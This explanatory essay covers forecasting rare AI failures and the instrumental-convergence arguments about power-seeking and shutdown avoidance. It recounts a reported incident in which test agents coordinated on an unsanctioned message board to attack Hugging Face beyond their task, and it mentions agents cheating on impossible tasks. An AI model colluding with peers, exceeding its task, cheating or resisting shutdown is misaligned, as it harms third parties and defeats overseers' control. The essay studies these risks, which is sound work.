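The ten highest scores depend heavily on which queries happen to be sampled. There is roughly a 10% chance that the highest of 1,000 test queries is a one-in-10,000 query, which would make the forecast too high. In the worked example, raising the highest test probability from 0.001 to 0.002 raises the forecast for ten million queries from 11% to 28%. Using ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it. Jones and colleagues did not give a margin of error for each forecast.

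More test queries reduce the noise, but the true relation may depart from a straight line beyond the tested range. The forecast is too low if the highest scores grow faster than the line, and too high if they level off. Schwarzer and Niekum found signs of levelling off in three of four measures taken from real conversations, including the length of replies and the probability of an offensive word. The direction of the error can therefore vary with the behaviour and the size of the test set, so a developer can't correct for it with a fixed safety margin.

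A rare type of query can cause a larger error. Suppose one query in 100,000 is of a type that the model fails on half the time. A set of 1,000 test queries has only a 1% chance of containing one, while ten million uses would include about 100 such queries and about 50 failures on them. If ordinary queries contain no information about this type, no curve fitted to them can reveal the problem.

### When future queries differ from past ones

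The method assumes that test queries and future queries come from the same source. This may be nearly true for ordinary use and fairly common faults. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with public conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations.

Rare failures are more sensitive to such changes. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources of queries can be almost identical overall and still differ by any amount in their highest scores. In the password game, taking the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack raised the squared error about 4.5-fold. Even innocent rewording can change the risk. When Angell and colleagues asked the model Phi-4 how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but it was 19% for one of 25 rewordings of the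 question.

A probability of failure is therefore meaningful only for a stated source of queries. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) specify that source by generating prompts from a fixed mathematical rule. They estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive replies, and their estimates varied substantially with the rule. They describe their figures as a common standard for comparing models, not as forecasts of real use.

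Attackers also make forecasting harder because they change their queries in response to the model. Jones and colleagues did not test forecasts against such attackers. They suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during a release and updating the forecast as new queries arrive. This would help with gradual changes in use but less with a sudden new attack.

### When failures are not independent

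The formula for the chance of at least one harmful output multiplies the chances that each query is harmless, which assumes that the outcomes are independent. If they are not, the expected number of failures may be right while the forecast of what will happen is badly wrong. Ten expected failures in ten million uses could mean about ten separate incidents, or a 1% chance of a single incident with 1,000 failures.

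Separate conversations with a chatbot are close to independent, although thousands of people may copy a successful jailbreak from the internet. The conversations also share one set of weights, so the estimates may not apply to a retrained copy with different weak points. AI agents that work at the same time, however, can influence one another directly.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

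Suppose a tester examined such agents one at a time and found that each had a one-in-1,000 chance of joining an attack. If 1,200 agents acted independently, an average of 1.2 would join, and the chance of ten or more joining would be less than one in a million.

Even with hindsight, no single rate per agent describes the incident. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board quickly joined the attack. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, about 2.3% of them joined overall, and at that rate only about 12 of the 533 would have. The agents that joined from this group recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but they expected it to help the group and were inclined to help their peers.

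In a simple model of such influence, each agent that misbehaves draws in R others on average, so one initial case leads to a total of 1/(1 − R) cases when R is below 1. The total is 2 for R = 0.5 and 10 for R = 0.9. If R is 1 or more, the number of agents within reach may be the only limit. Tests of isolated agents can measure how often initial cases occur, but not R.

Communication was probably not the only reason the agents behaved alike. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, most of the activity came from a single internal model. Many of the agents had also been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, which gave them a similar reason to cheat. METR could not run experiments on that model, so it could not measure how often its agents would have attacked on their own.

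Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, an earlier sign that they were not isolated. A forecaster who knew this would have had good reason to test whole groups of agents.

However, group tests take far more resources. If 1,200 agents can influence one another, a run with all of them counts as one observation of the group's behaviour, not 1,200. Even after 100 such runs without an attack, the chance of an attack in the next run could be as high as 3%.

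## Predicting the outcome from the goal, as with a chess engine

Forecasts based on past failures work best for outcomes similar to those testers have already seen. A forecaster who knows a system's goal can sometimes predict a new outcome without predicting any of the steps that lead to it, as in the standard example of chess.

### A winner whose moves nobody can predict

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky considered what a weak chess player can predict about a game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and an ordinary grandmaster. The weak player can only guess that each will make the move that looks best to a weak player, so the guess is the same for both. Yet the weak player can predict that Kasparov will probably win, and a loss would count against that prediction.

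Yudkowsky's other example is a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but can confidently predict that they will reach the airport. To predict this, the visitor has to know that the friend wants to get there, can plan a route and knows the city, but doesn't have to know where the trip starts.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the argument to AI in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. People can't predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish 17, but they can easily predict that it will beat them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict its actions and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goal.

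Chess ratings put numbers on such forecasts. In the Elo system, a player with rating A who meets a player with rating B has an expected score of

E = 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 800 points gives 1/1.01, or 0.99. The formula contains nothing about moves, so an 800-point lead doesn't help anyone guess the next one. The forecast has some error, since weaker players have won more often than Elo's original model predicted, but thousands of recorded games make that error measurable.

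### Steering and averaging

The result of a chess game and the temperature of a gas are both easier to predict than the details behind them, but for different reasons. If a ball falls through rows of pins, anyone who knows the chance of a bounce to the left or right at each pin can calculate where it will probably land. The same method fails to predict the result of Kasparov's games. If the weak player assigned a probability to each move Kasparov could make, and then picked moves for him at random in those proportions, the simulated Kasparov would play weakly and lose most games. The probabilities don't account for the fact that Kasparov chooses each move because it helps him win.

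A steered outcome is steady because later actions make up for earlier disturbances, whereas an average is steady because independent fluctuations cancel. If a road is closed, the driver takes another. A thermostat corrects for disturbances in a simple way. Someone who sets it to 20°C can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room.

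A ball rolling into a basin of attraction, like a chess engine, reaches the same end from many starting points. But the ball can't climb a ridge to reach a lower valley on the other side, while the engine can give up its queen to force checkmate ten moves later. Someone can use the engine's skill to predict the result only if they know its goal. An engine secretly set to lose as fast as possible would use the same skill to produce the opposite result.

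### What a handicap changes

Chess is unusually well suited to this kind of forecast because the rules are fixed, everyone knows the goal, and both sides start with the same pieces. In 2020 the engine Komodo played six games against the grandmaster David Smerdon without one of its knights. It won the first game and lost the other five, although it would have been the clear favourite with a full set of pieces.

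The handicap needed to reverse the result also changes as engines improve. In March 2024 a version of the engine Leela, playing without a knight, lost 7–3 to the grandmaster David Navara. Its developers then gave it a network specialised for handicap games. In December, again without a knight, it beat another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, with six wins, one loss and seven draws. Someone relying on the March result would have predicted the wrong winner in December, although the two matches are only a rough measure of the improvement because the opponents were different and many of the games were fast.

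### When nobody knows the goal

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes three ways to predict what a highly intelligent system will do. The first two use knowledge of its goals, either because its designers gave it a known goal or because it inherited its motives from a copied human brain. The third can be used even when its goals are unknown. It relies on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that some means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, serve so many goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

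Steve Omohundro illustrated the idea with a chess-playing robot in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A robot whose only goal is to play good chess has a reason to stop people from turning it off, because it can't play while it is off. It also has a reason to protect its goal from changes, because with a different goal it might stop playing. More computing power would improve its play, and *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that it could use money to buy chess books and tutors. The robot can have these motives without its designers giving it a desire for survival or wealth.

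Stockfish plays chess far better than any person, but it does nothing to stop anyone from switching it off, because it considers only moves on the board. The argument therefore assumes a system that can foresee its own shutdown, can act to prevent it, and chooses actions by their expected results. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to become like this, because inconsistent preferences are wasteful. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever at its own expense. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also assumes agents that maximise expected results, but doubts that arguments like Omohundro's show that advanced AI must do so.

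### A theorem about shutdown

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a certain reward. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave.

Suppose that an agent maximizes its long-run average reward and can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the states in 24 ways. Shutdown receives the highest reward in 6 of them, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown in the other 18. If there were 99 other states instead of 3, the optimal policy would avoid shutdown in 99% of the assignments.

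The general proof swaps rewards between states. If shutdown is best under some arrangement of rewards, swapping its reward with another state's makes that state best. Arrangements that favour shutdown therefore can't outnumber those that favour the alternatives. More generally, if one action leaves the agent with the same long-run options as another, apart from their labels, plus some extra ones, optimal policies tend to choose the first. Turner and colleagues define power as the average ability to achieve a range of goals, and by this definition keeping options open usually gives an agent more power.

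The theorem assumes that the agent can see the full state of its world and acts optimally. "Most" means most arrangements of the rewards, with each counted equally. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

They also concede that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) addresses this by replacing optimality with a weaker condition. In one example, a rule takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses option A if the number is 1 and option B otherwise. The rule doesn't optimise anything, but five of its six settings lead to B. The result covers any decision-maker whose choice can be redirected in this way by changing a setting, which excludes a system that always chooses A.

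*The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a further extension by Krakovna and Kramar. They consider all the goals that would fit an agent's behaviour in training and argue that an agent that learns one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their setup is closer to how AI systems acquire goals, but the conclusion still depends on which of those goals training tends to produce.

### Trained goals are not random draws

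Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that counting possible goals tells us little about which goals training produces. Most people would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. Swapping the values they place on these acts is mathematically possible, but their upbringing makes it very unlikely. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options multiplies the number of ways to assign values so that a crime ranks highest, but it doesn't make anyone more likely to commit one.

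Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but reply that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad is right that the theorem can't settle this. The forecast depends on how often a particular training method produces each kind of goal, and none of these works measures that.

The counts also depend on how someone divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland had 100 states in the four-state example, one of them would be best in about 97% of arrangements, so most agents would choose to go there. Defenders of the theorem could answer that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, but then the number of states is no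 guide to how likely an agent is to avoid shutdown. Omohundro's argument survives this objection better because it depends on what the robot can no longer do after shutdown, not on the number of states.

Thorstad also points out that an agent may find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Most people could use more money but would not rob a bank, because they care about other things too. To predict a catastrophe, a forecaster would have to show that an AI system would pursue power even if doing so permanently disempowered humanity.

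Even an agent that does want power may be hard to predict. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of agents with unknown goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and makes the other nine equally likely. The other option lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each.

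| What the agent wants | Chance of success if it rules out one outcome | Chance of success if it favours one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Any of nine outcomes | 100% | 92% |
| One particular outcome | 11% | 25% |

An easily pleased agent chooses to rule out an outcome, while a hard-to-please agent chooses to favour one. The forecast is stronger when an agent could gain near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome helps with almost any goal. If there are many powerful agents and seeking power is risky, Tarsney thinks convergence may be of fairly little use in predicting what an AI system will do.

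### Evidence that a system is steering

To predict an AI system's outcome from its goal, a tester would need evidence that the system steers strongly towards a particular outcome. The clearest sign would be reaching the same outcome from many starting points while its actions vary. Testers could also block its usual route. A system that only follows a learned routine would stop or repeat the failed action, while one that steers towards an outcome would find another route, even one that looked worse at first.

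An agent's repeated success doesn't necessarily show what its goal is. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. In new environments with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. A tester therefore has to create situations where the possible goals conflict, and predict the result before running the test.

Testers could use handicaps to measure how strongly an AI system steers toward its goal. Before ratings existed, chess players graded amateurs by the advantage they needed against a master, so a "rook player" needed an extra rook. Testers could likewise reduce an AI system's time, tools or information until it usually failed. A short run of successes would not be enough to show that the system is reliable, since twenty in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. Even a long run would be evidence only about similar obstacles, and only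 if the system did not behave differently because it recognised the test.

Current language models pass such tests for some tasks, such as winning games or fixing programs. There is less evidence that they steadily pursue hidden goals of their own. Hägele and colleagues found that the models' errors are often scattered.

### The pessimistic forecast and the replies

Yudkowsky and Soares use the chess argument to support a pessimistic forecast. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they observe that systems come to agree as they get better at prediction, because there is only one reality to predict. Systems that get better at steering toward outcomes need not agree on which outcomes to pursue, just as two equally skilled generals can fight on opposite sides. More training may correct an AI system's false predictions without correcting its goal, and if that goal is bad for people,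 greater skill makes a bad outcome more certain. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers could in principle give an AI a good goal, but think this is hard because no simple score measures how good a goal is.

The chess analogy supports only part of this forecast, because in chess everyone knows the engine's goal. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a system's goal conflicts seriously with human interests, and that the system would prevail in 99% of such conflicts. The risk is then about 30%, and nearly all the uncertainty is about the goal.

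Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no one can look up the goal of a trained system. If "goal" is a summary of what the system does, knowing the goal already requires predicting its behaviour. If the goal is something the system learned, training may not reveal what it is. They imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze and later, given red paint, covers the floor with it. This is a problem for optimists who assume that a system has the goal its developers intended. Pessimists can reply that they don't need to know the goal, because most goals would give the system a reason to seek power. But that reply depends on the disputed assumption that training could produce almost any goal.

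Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also suspect that nobody can predict whether a highly intelligent system will be safe. They argue that no such system can be certain of its own decisions before it has thought them through, because if a simple method could predict them, the system could use that method on itself. Their argument seems too strong. A grandmaster can be confident of beating a beginner before considering a move, and a forecast can be useful without being certain, as long as its error is known.

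Thorstad replies to the pessimists that language models already understand what people mean. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research into a cure for cancer, GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence against the crudest fears about misread instructions, but it is weak evidence about how models will behave, because the models that cheated in peralice's tests would presumably also have called cheating wrong if someone had asked.

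Tarsney notes that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, but doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals or that aligning them will be hard. A power-seeking agent wouldn't necessarily succeed. People would begin a conflict with a large advantage, because they control the power stations, factories and data centres. But developers may lose that advantage by letting AI systems run more of these facilities, and the Leela matches show that a handicap large enough for one version may be too small for the next.
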